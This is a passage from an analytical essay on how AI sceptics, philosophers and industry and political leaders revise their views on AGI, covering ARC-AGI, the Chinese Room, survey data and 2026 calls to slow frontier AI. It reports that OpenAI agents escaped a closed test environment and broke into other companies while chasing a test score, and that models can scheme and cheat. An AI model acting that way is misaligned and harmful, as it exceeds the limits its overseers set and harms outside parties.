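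Marcus warned in August 2023 that generative AI might prove a dud. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, from November 2026, Marcus (2026) admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. He thinks the fall has now begun, citing six-month drops of 29% in the shares of Nvidia and 54% in those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Even if he is right, a crash would show that investors paid too much, not that the technology had failed, since the internet kept working after its own bubble burst in 2000.

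People who expect gradual progress also disagree about whether the AI market will crash. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) both doubt that AGI will come by 2027. Remmelt gave himself about a one-in-four chance of winning a bet on a crash by the end of 2026, while Marcus gave him about 4%. One of their criteria is a quarter in which Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion. That revenue was about $51 billion in one quarter of late 2025, so the criterion might not be met even if the share price fell steeply.

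A single bet can combine claims made by different sceptics. In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet against short timelines. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one item on a list had happened by the end of 2025. The list included scores in mathematics and programming, a robot that reliably washes dishes, and a Tesla that rarely makes a major mistake. They could lose because of fast progress on the test scores alone, which would not address LeCun's objection about the physical world. By 2025 Besiroglu was on the optimistic side of a bet with Daniel Litt about research papers. This is consistent with his earlier position, because the two bets cover different claims.

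### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts have long accused sceptics of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics said that it wasn't thinking. She also noticed that successful programs became ordinary software, which left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler had already said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People now call this pattern the AI effect.

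A change of standard is sometimes a fair correction. Readers can tell whether it is by checking what the person said about the task before a machine did it.

| What the person said beforehand | What they owe after the machine succeeds |
|---|---|
| Any machine that can do this is intelligent (the task is sufficient) | Accept that the machine is intelligent, or admit that the standard was wrong |
| Any intelligent machine could do this (the task is necessary) | Drop one reason for doubt |
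| No machine will ever do this | Admit a failed forecast |

Someone who said a task was necessary for general intelligence may still have to revise their view a little when a machine performs it. If every generally intelligent system would pass, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the chance that a narrow system, one without general intelligence, would pass too. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that a new system is generally intelligent. If she thought a narrow system had a 20% chance of passing, the ratio is 5 and her estimate should rise to 36%. If she thought it had a 90% chance, her estimate should rise only to 11%. A sceptic who said a test was very hard for narrow systems, but doesn't change her estimate at all when a machine passes it, needs to explain why.

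Chess is a clear case of a task that people named as sufficient evidence of intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI, wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone would need general intelligence. He conceded the point in 1996, when Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, saying that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Deep Blue went on to beat Kasparov in 1997, though it could do nothing except play chess. By the test, Hofstadter moved the goalposts, but he acknowledged it and had a good reason. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which showed that a machine could play superb chess by a method useless for almost everything else.

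Alan Turing proposed the conversation test in 1950 and treated passing it as good enough to replace the question of whether machines can think. He did not treat passing as necessary, since he allowed that a machine might think quite unlike a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine for five minutes. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character.

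Anyone who accepted Turing's test as sufficient should now say either that GPT-4.5 thinks or that the test was a bad one. Marcus does not face that choice, because he rejected the test in *The New Yorker* in 2014, after a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy had fooled some judges. He proposed that a machine should instead watch an unfamiliar programme and answer questions about it. Ten years later, nearly the same task was first on his list with Brundage.

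### ARC-AGI and the missing sentence

ARC-AGI is a more delicate case because ARC Prize both set the test and judged what passing it meant. When Astra scored 99.9% using OpenAI's own memory method, ARC Prize declined to call it AGI and said it had made clear at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

The launch documents do not contain that phrase, though someone may have used it at the launch event. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives human and machine scores but does not say what a full score would prove. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the test measures the gap between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target" that will require new versions of the test. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* concluded from low scores that "we do not yet have AGI" and called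 the dataset "the receipt."

These statements treat passing the test as necessary for AGI, so failure proves that AGI is absent, while success closes one gap. No ARC Prize document here treats passing as sufficient, so the organisation applied its original standard fairly when it refused to announce AGI in September, even if it remembered its own warning too favourably. François Chollet had made much the same point in December 2024, after o3 scored highly on the first ARC-AGI test, and results on the next version supported him. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the publicly released o3 scored about 3% in April 2025, compared with 60% for an average person.

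Testers could keep adding necessary tests forever, so it also matters whether they have said what would end the series. Chollet did so in the same post, writing that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That standard is demanding, but he published it well before Astra.

ARC Prize did change one rule in OpenAI's favour. *ARC-AGI-3* had said that the official leaderboard would not use a harness (special software around the model). ARC Prize now also reports scores achieved with a company's own memory method, labelled separately so that readers can still make the original comparison.

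### Enthusiasts and their missed dates

The same test applies to people who predict AGI by a given year and then name a later one. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts that had come due, rates Musk's forecast "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In January 2026 Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be no later than 2027. A new date is reasonable if the forecaster explains what went wrong with the old one, as the *AI 2027* authors did, but giving a later year without an explanation is moving the goalposts.

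The same review marks a forecast by Aidan McLau as false. He gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025. The verdict is a little harsh, because nobody can judge a 60% forecast from a single case.

Enthusiasts can also loosen the definition of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say some recent claims of AGI succeed only by redefining it as high test scores or as a share of economic work. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had been achieved, using a definition that an AI agent could meet by creating a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

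Anthropic has given sceptics a more specific forecast to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the company's forecast of "powerful AI". Anthropic's description includes skill beyond the most capable humans, work on tasks lasting weeks, and millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood finds it unclear how literally to take this description. If Anthropic says in early 2027 that a much weaker system fits it, the company will have lowered the standard set by its own forecast.

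### What has moved sceptics, and what could not

Sceptics have changed their views most readily when a machine passed a test they had chosen themselves. Chollet changed his view of AI's abilities after o3 solved his puzzles, and Litt changed his odds on a bet whose terms he had accepted. Marcus conceded that Astra was a real advance after it did well on games designed so that memorisation would not help.

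Marcus complains that enthusiasts got an early look at Astra and sceptics did not. A company that wanted to persuade him could let him and other critics choose and seal tasks in advance, then run them on a new model before its release. Failures would be as informative as successes, and neither side could say afterwards that the test had been easy.

More capable models could settle the bet with Brundage, and a robot that learned housework from a single demonstration would meet LeCun's challenge. But the robot might not settle his argument about language models. If it combined a language model with a learned model of the physical world, both he and his opponents could cite it as evidence for their side, and only someone who knew its design could tell which part made it able to learn the task.

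The dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is about how quickly hospitals, courts and firms change. If AI passed every available test in 2028 and the economy were still growing at 2% a year in 2035, they would have been right about the pace. If growth instead jumped to 10% by 2030, they would have been wrong, even if AI still made silly mistakes. Bender could accept either outcome without changing her mind about what to call the machines.

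## Philosophers on machine intelligence and machine minds

Many philosophers' objections to AI, like Bender's, are about what a word means or what a mental state is. If a biologist says that no program will ever predict the shapes of proteins, a program that does so would disprove the claim. But a philosopher who says that a program could answer every question perfectly and still understand nothing can follow every capability milestone closely and find no reason to revise that view.

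Other philosophers have made claims about performance, or think that intelligence is nothing more than good enough performance. Some have also forecast dates, as attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI did in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

### Dreyfus and Searle

Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in a 1965 report for RAND, which he expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers were then writing explicit rules for handling symbols, but Dreyfus argued that people rarely think by following such rules. A good chess player looks straight at the part of the board that matters, and a listener knows which sense of an ambiguous word fits because she knows how people live. He thought nobody could write down all this background knowledge, because each rule would need further rules about when it was relevant. He therefore expected programs to stall at complicated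 games and ordinary language.

Computers have since mastered chess and become fluent in conversation. Deep Blue won at chess by searching huge numbers of positions, a method Dreyfus had thought hopeless. Neural networks, which learn from examples, made fluent conversation possible. These results count against his forecasts but partly support his criticism of rule-based programs, which never managed ordinary conversation.

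In 1992 Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoided part of his objection, but he argued that a network would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do. Language models have neither, yet they usually pick out what matters in a question. A defender of Dreyfus, who died in 2017, could say that the models learn what is relevant from text written by people, and that they sometimes get it wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) mentions models that solve advanced mathematics problems but can fail on variations of the riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. If such failures become rare in models without bodies, little of the 1992 argument will be left.

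In the Chinese Room thought experiment, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also handles symbols only by their form, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the computer can do.

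Searle assumed from the start that the answers were perfect, so a better chatbot does not weaken his argument. Adding a camera would not weaken it either, because its signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could have a mind.

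His opponents therefore have to attack the reasoning. The best-known reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. Other critics say the story misleads people about scale. Suppose a model has a trillion connections and needs one multiplication for each to produce a word. A man doing one multiplication a second would need about 32,000 years per word. Nobody can picture that process well enough to trust a hunch about whether it involves understanding. Searle's defenders can still reply that the symbols mean nothing to the man, however many he handles.

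### The PhilPapers surveys

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, has surveyed philosophers twice. According to PhilPapers, 3,226 people took the first survey in November 2009, including 1,803 philosophy faculty members or PhDs. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, up from 30 in 2009.

PhilPapers compares its 2009 and 2020 surveys in two ways, which helps to separate changes of mind from turnover in the profession. It compares answers from 99 departments in 2009 with answers from 100 comparable departments in 2020, where hiring and retirement could explain a change. It also compares the answers of people who took both surveys. On most questions, this group's overall position moved by only a few percentage points in eleven years. Individual changes in opposite directions may have cancelled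 out, but a rapid swing of opinion about AI would still be unusual for this profession.

The 2009 survey had no question about AI, so the 2020 answers do not show a trend.

| 2020 question | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Some current AI systems are conscious | 3% | 82% |
| Some future AI systems will be conscious | 39% | 27% |
| The Chinese Room understands Chinese | 18% | 67% |

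Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, favoured by about a third of respondents. It holds that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. A functionalist can accept that a machine might be conscious but deny that any existing machine has the right organisation. The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that many philosophers reasoned in roughly this way. A new kind of AI system could therefore change their answer about current AI without changing their philosophy.

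Philosophers answered the second PhilPapers survey in October and November 2020, after the release of GPT-3 but two years before ChatGPT. There appears to be no third survey, so nobody has measured how the profession as a whole responded to the later systems that changed many other people's views.

### Where philosophers divide

Philosophers who study language models often distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is the underlying ability. A model may answer correctly because the question was in its training data, or fail because the test required something irrelevant to that ability. Millière and Buckner also warn against arguing that a model trained to predict the next word can do nothing else. The same reasoning would imply that people can do nothing but reproduce, because natural selection favoured reproduction.

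Much of the remaining disagreement is about how demanding each concept is.

| Concept | A demanding account | A less demanding account |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Words need a connection to the world that text alone cannot supply | Words keep the reference that earlier speakers gave them |
| Belief | A stable state that doesn't depend on how someone asks | Whatever attitude best explains coherent behaviour |
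| Reasoning | A thinker must take her premises to justify her conclusion | Steps must follow the structure of a problem, whatever its content |
| Consciousness | It depends on the workings of a living body | It depends on organisation, which other materials could share |

A philosopher who thought models could not reason might decide that they can after learning something new about them. The philosopher might also decide this after adopting a less demanding account of reasoning, which would not be a change of mind about AI.

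Experiments on a model's internal workings can sometimes help where test scores do not. Millière and Buckner describe one in which researchers trained a small model only on records of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the pieces on the board. When they altered the pattern to flip one piece, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. This suggests that the model had learned something about the board itself, though later work found a collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent picture.

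Other researchers tried to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true. Their detectors did worse than chance on negated versions of the training sentences, so they were probably responding to some other feature. Such results are relevant to whether models have stable beliefs, but they do not affect Searle's argument, which applies whatever rules the book contains.

### The claim that general intelligence is already here

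In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, who argue that language models already have human-level general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out their reasoning, which has roughly these steps:

1. General intelligence means competence across many fields, with real depth in each.
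2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, human-like workings or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or universally expert.
3. People infer each other's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. The evidence comes in three levels: adequate conversation, expert work such as Olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. Current models reach the first two, and few people reach the third.
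5. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models do too.

Several philosophers replied in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin objected to the third step. He wrote that an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He added that it matters where behaviour comes from. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations.

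The table shows that giving good answers is not the same as being intelligent, but it does not show that language models lack intelligence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, about as many as the atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but a table covering even the sensible conversations would be impossibly large. Maudlin rightly considers the table's size irrelevant to what intelligence is, but it is relevant to the evidence, because a machine that cannot store the table must produce its answers some other way. Language models also write text that was not in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount.

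His point about fruit is harder to answer. In Bayesian terms, an essay's likelihood ratio can depend on who wrote it. A good essay from an unaided student is strong evidence of understanding, because a student without understanding could hardly have written it. The same essay is weaker evidence when it comes from a system trained on millions of essays, so Chen and colleagues need to show that it is still strong enough.

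Other commenters questioned how the article handles objections. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that models have no goals of their own by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when someone consulted it. Will Conner replied that general intelligence might well include forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues had assumed it doesn't. Daniel Story pointed out that they start from a definition based on the cognitive tasks humans can do, then treat a demand for bodily skills as bias in favour of humans. They could fix this by saying which human tasks count, but they would then have to defend the list.

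Kenny Easwaran doubted that humans have *general* intelligence at all. If human abilities are also a patchwork, a model could match people without being general. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related objection, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to the label AGI, and finds the question more troublesome than their answer. Each side of this debate can accuse the other of changing the standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, for instance, argue that the term AGI originally stressed adaptability in new situations. They note that pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, yet no one concluded that pigeons reason flexibly.

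As in other disputes over the term AGI, a philosopher persuaded by the *Nature* article might change what he calls the models but not his forecasts about them.

Some critics hold that AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system AGI would require us to model. This is a claim about what anyone can build, so new AI abilities are more relevant to it than to Searle's argument. The essay responds that recent audits have undermined the benchmark evidence. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) replies that there is no generally accepted proof that any essential part of cognition, except possibly conscious experience, is beyond computation.

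### The mood on philosophy blogs

One early reply to the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* said that the *Nature* article's conclusion had been true for more than two years, and the next said "No, of course not." The editor then asked for arguments. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a later post on the same blog, Kaufman complained that colleagues were fawning over AI and had revived functionalism, which he called a "dead letter". Several readers objected that functionalism had never died, and one pointed to its lead in the 2020 survey.

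These exchanges show that some philosophers feel strongly and that at least one thinks his colleagues have changed. They cannot show how many have changed, because readers chose whether to comment. Philosophers are also poor judges of opinion in their own field. When 727 people tried to predict the results of the 2009 survey, their guesses were often far off.

### Forecasts of conscious AI

Consciousness here means subjective experience, the ability to see, hear or feel from a point of view. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to have it. Some think consciousness depends on the biology of living things. Others think a machine could be conscious but that current models lack features which leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. On this second view, engineers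 might be able to add the missing features.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind and co-editor of the PhilPapers surveys, put numbers on this in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?*, a talk from November 2022 that he published the next year. He gave the language models of the time less than a 10% chance of being conscious. He then suggested that it would be reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that within a decade developers would build systems with senses, a unified agency and the other missing features, and at least a 50% chance that such systems would be conscious:

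0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

He does not appear to have published new percentages since. If developers built such a system tomorrow, the first factor would rise to 1 and the estimate to 50%, even if his view of what consciousness requires stayed the same. A revised figure would therefore not show, without an explanation, that he had changed that view.

Chalmers also helped to run *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed the forecasts of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists, including philosophers, AI experts and forecasters, in February and March 2025. The table gives the median probability that a conscious AI or other conscious computer system will exist by each date.

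| By | AI researchers | US public | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of survey (specialists: 2025) | 1% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 2030 | – | – | 20% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% | – |
| 2040 | – | – | 40% |
| 2050 | – | – | 50% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% | 65% |

Dreksler and colleagues also asked some respondents by what year AI would have subjective experience. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 among both researchers and the public. These respondents could not answer "never", which may have made the dates too early. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. That answer is inconsistent with a 90% chance by any date, yet the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075. As with the public's dates for AGI, many respondents had probably not settled on a view.

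The specialists' 50% date is the same, but they answered a different question. Caviola and Saad set a stricter standard by counting only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, but they also counted simulated brains. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. For 2040, the median estimate was 50% among AI research and policy experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters.

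Participants also guessed the median answer for 2040 in their own group. The philosophers and other academics were nearly right, but the AI experts guessed 32% on average when the actual median was 50%. Caviola and Saad suggest that social pressure may keep people from stating early dates openly, as Kuran's theory of hidden opinions would predict. An unusually enthusiastic sample would also produce this gap.

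One participant wrote that people expected conscious machines to arrive before AGI until large language models appeared, and now expect the reverse. People may have changed their expectations without good reason, by repeatedly deciding that consciousness needs something more than whatever AI has just achieved.

New AI abilities may change the public's views more than researchers'. Most of the public in the 2024 survey thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers disagreed in every case. If an AI system writes a good novel, a reader who held the public's view has to conclude either that the system is conscious or that writing a novel doesn't require consciousness, while most researchers wouldn't have to change their view.

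In a survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users were more inclined to do so. This result is more compatible with the public's median of 5% than it seems, because that median means at least half of respondents did not rule out conscious AI in 2024.

### How to tell whether philosophers have shifted

In 1950 Turing predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport thinks the use of words has changed but educated opinion has not. A count of philosophers who write that a model "reasons" or "believes" would therefore be poor evidence that their opinions have changed, since many use such words for convenience. A count of published articles would also be poor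 evidence, because journals print what is new and disputed.

Asking the same people the 2020 questions again would provide much better evidence, especially if researchers analyzed the answers together. If more philosophers called current AI conscious while support for functionalism stayed at a third, they would probably be applying their old theories to new systems. If support for functionalism rose too, AI might have changed their theories. A rise in the share who say that the Chinese Room understands would be the most surprising result, because no new model affects Searle's premises.

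Researchers should also record in advance which features each philosopher thinks would make a machine conscious, so that anyone can later check whether philosophers have changed their criteria. The 39% who in 2020 expected conscious AI would be a good group to start with.

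## Political and business leaders

Heads of companies and governments rarely answer surveys under their own names, so most of the evidence about their opinions comes from what they sign, say and do in public. These actions reflect their interests as well as their beliefs. An executive who calls AI dangerous may believe it, but may also want to retain employees who worry about AI or encourage rules that hurt a rival.

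### How to read a public act

An act is stronger evidence of a belief if people without that belief would be unlikely to do it. Suppose that 90% of executives who fear advanced AI would sign a short letter about its dangers, and that 60% of other executives would sign for the publicity. Fearful executives are then 1.5 times as likely as the others to sign. Suppose also that 30% of fearful executives, but only 3% of the others, would delay their most important product by two months. Fearful executives are then 10 times as likely to delay. If we start with a 50% chance that an executive is fearful, a signature alone raises it to 60%, and a delay alone raises it to 91%.

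Keeping to schedule is weaker evidence in the other direction. Most of the fearful executives in this example don't delay anything either, so the chance that an executive is fearful falls only from 50% to 42%.

Courts give special weight to a statement against the speaker's own interest. This reasoning is hard to apply to AI companies because their interest is often unclear. A warning that a product could escape control may frighten customers or advertise how powerful the product is. A rule that slows every company may reduce the leading company's sales or protect its lead.

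### Statements from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers. The statement did not commit them to any action. Altman had already expressed a similar view in 2015, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

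Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. About two weeks before the letter appeared, he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI. He may have wanted everyone to pause while preparing to compete if they didn't, but founding a company took far more commitment than signing a letter.

Altman's position on regulation changed with the political climate. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that he favoured an agency to license the most capable AI systems. In May 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, he told a Republican senator that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind about regulation or adapted to his audience.

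The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a more demanding statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed an earlier statement about risk that required nothing of them, but they did not sign this one, which would have stopped their companies' main project. Money is one possible reason. Another is the argument, which Amodei has long made, that authoritarian states would build the technology if democracies held back.

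### The incidents and the employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had asked them to attack those companies. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents involving its own models.

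Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to limit the pace of AI development to give society time to adapt.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. An early version listed 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

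The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not promise to do so. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similarly conditional terms, saying that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it (statement reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

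The letter may have mattered more for what the signatories learned about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. In a threshold model, common knowledge lets people who were waiting for others' support see that they already have it.

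### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July break-in, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

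He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Amodei planned to give the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops.

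Amodei had already warned of civilisation-level damage from AI in January, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes, but he had changed his view of what a slowdown could achieve. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Current models can scheme, cheat and attack computers, and he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them in a year or two.

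Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but their leaders differed in how far they went.

| Leader | Response | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Agreed that companies need to pace development | Outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | None |
| Hassabis | Called the essay a step towards the right path, with details still to settle | None |

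The quotations come from Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* adds that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI. Altman also wrote that companies could start without new laws or an exemption from competition rules, which Amodei thought they might need to coordinate.

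ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and had pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Musk's three-word post sounded more supportive of a slowdown, but delaying a product is a bigger commitment than posting a sentence.

### Trump and the White House accord

Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown and blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Yet on 29 September he unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*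 reports that Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

Companies that signed agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls on their models' behaviour, including safeguards against unintended hacking;
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the other three.

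None of these restricts how fast a company develops AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators 17 days earlier, so signing required little more of them.

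For the same reason, the accord is poor evidence that Trump had changed his mind. He responded to concerns he had just called exaggerated, but left companies free to continue. The Associated Press reported that he vowed at the time never to "stifle" AI, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a definition within 60 days. Officials who use the term because of this order may not believe that superintelligence exists or is close.

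### The November announcements

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both went further. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next model from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continued.

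In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also wanted the government to be able to halt the training or release of models that failed safety standards. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own.

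The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days suggests how much Amodei thinks his company can risk doing alone. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety improved. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would publish its perplexity results even though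 they are commercially sensitive. OpenAI also said that its pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position" for him because he loves technological acceleration. He had not signed the call to ban superintelligence thirteen months earlier, and he still wants to build it. But he runs OpenAI, so proposing a ceiling on its product is a larger change than signing the extinction statement was, and publishing figures that could help rivals makes the change more credible.

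### Capability results, incidents or one another

These leaders' reactions to capability milestones are hard to date because the heads of AI companies see their own models long before the public does. GPT-6 Astra came out nine days before Amodei's September essay, but he dates the acceleration that worried him to the summer, and he could have seen it inside Anthropic.

The employees' letter is better evidence that faster progress helped change opinions. It does not mention the break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, and gives the automation of AI research as its reason. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had evaluated AI for three years, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a scientist at Google, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions.

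Altman is the clearest case of a leader who reacted to an incident. He said the break-in had affected him strongly, and OpenAI stopped training, which was expensive. Amodei named the break-in as one of his two reasons in September. But he had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published before the break-in, that politics was too slow for AI. He also said no incident had caused the delay in November. Trump heard the same news and kept supporting rapid development.

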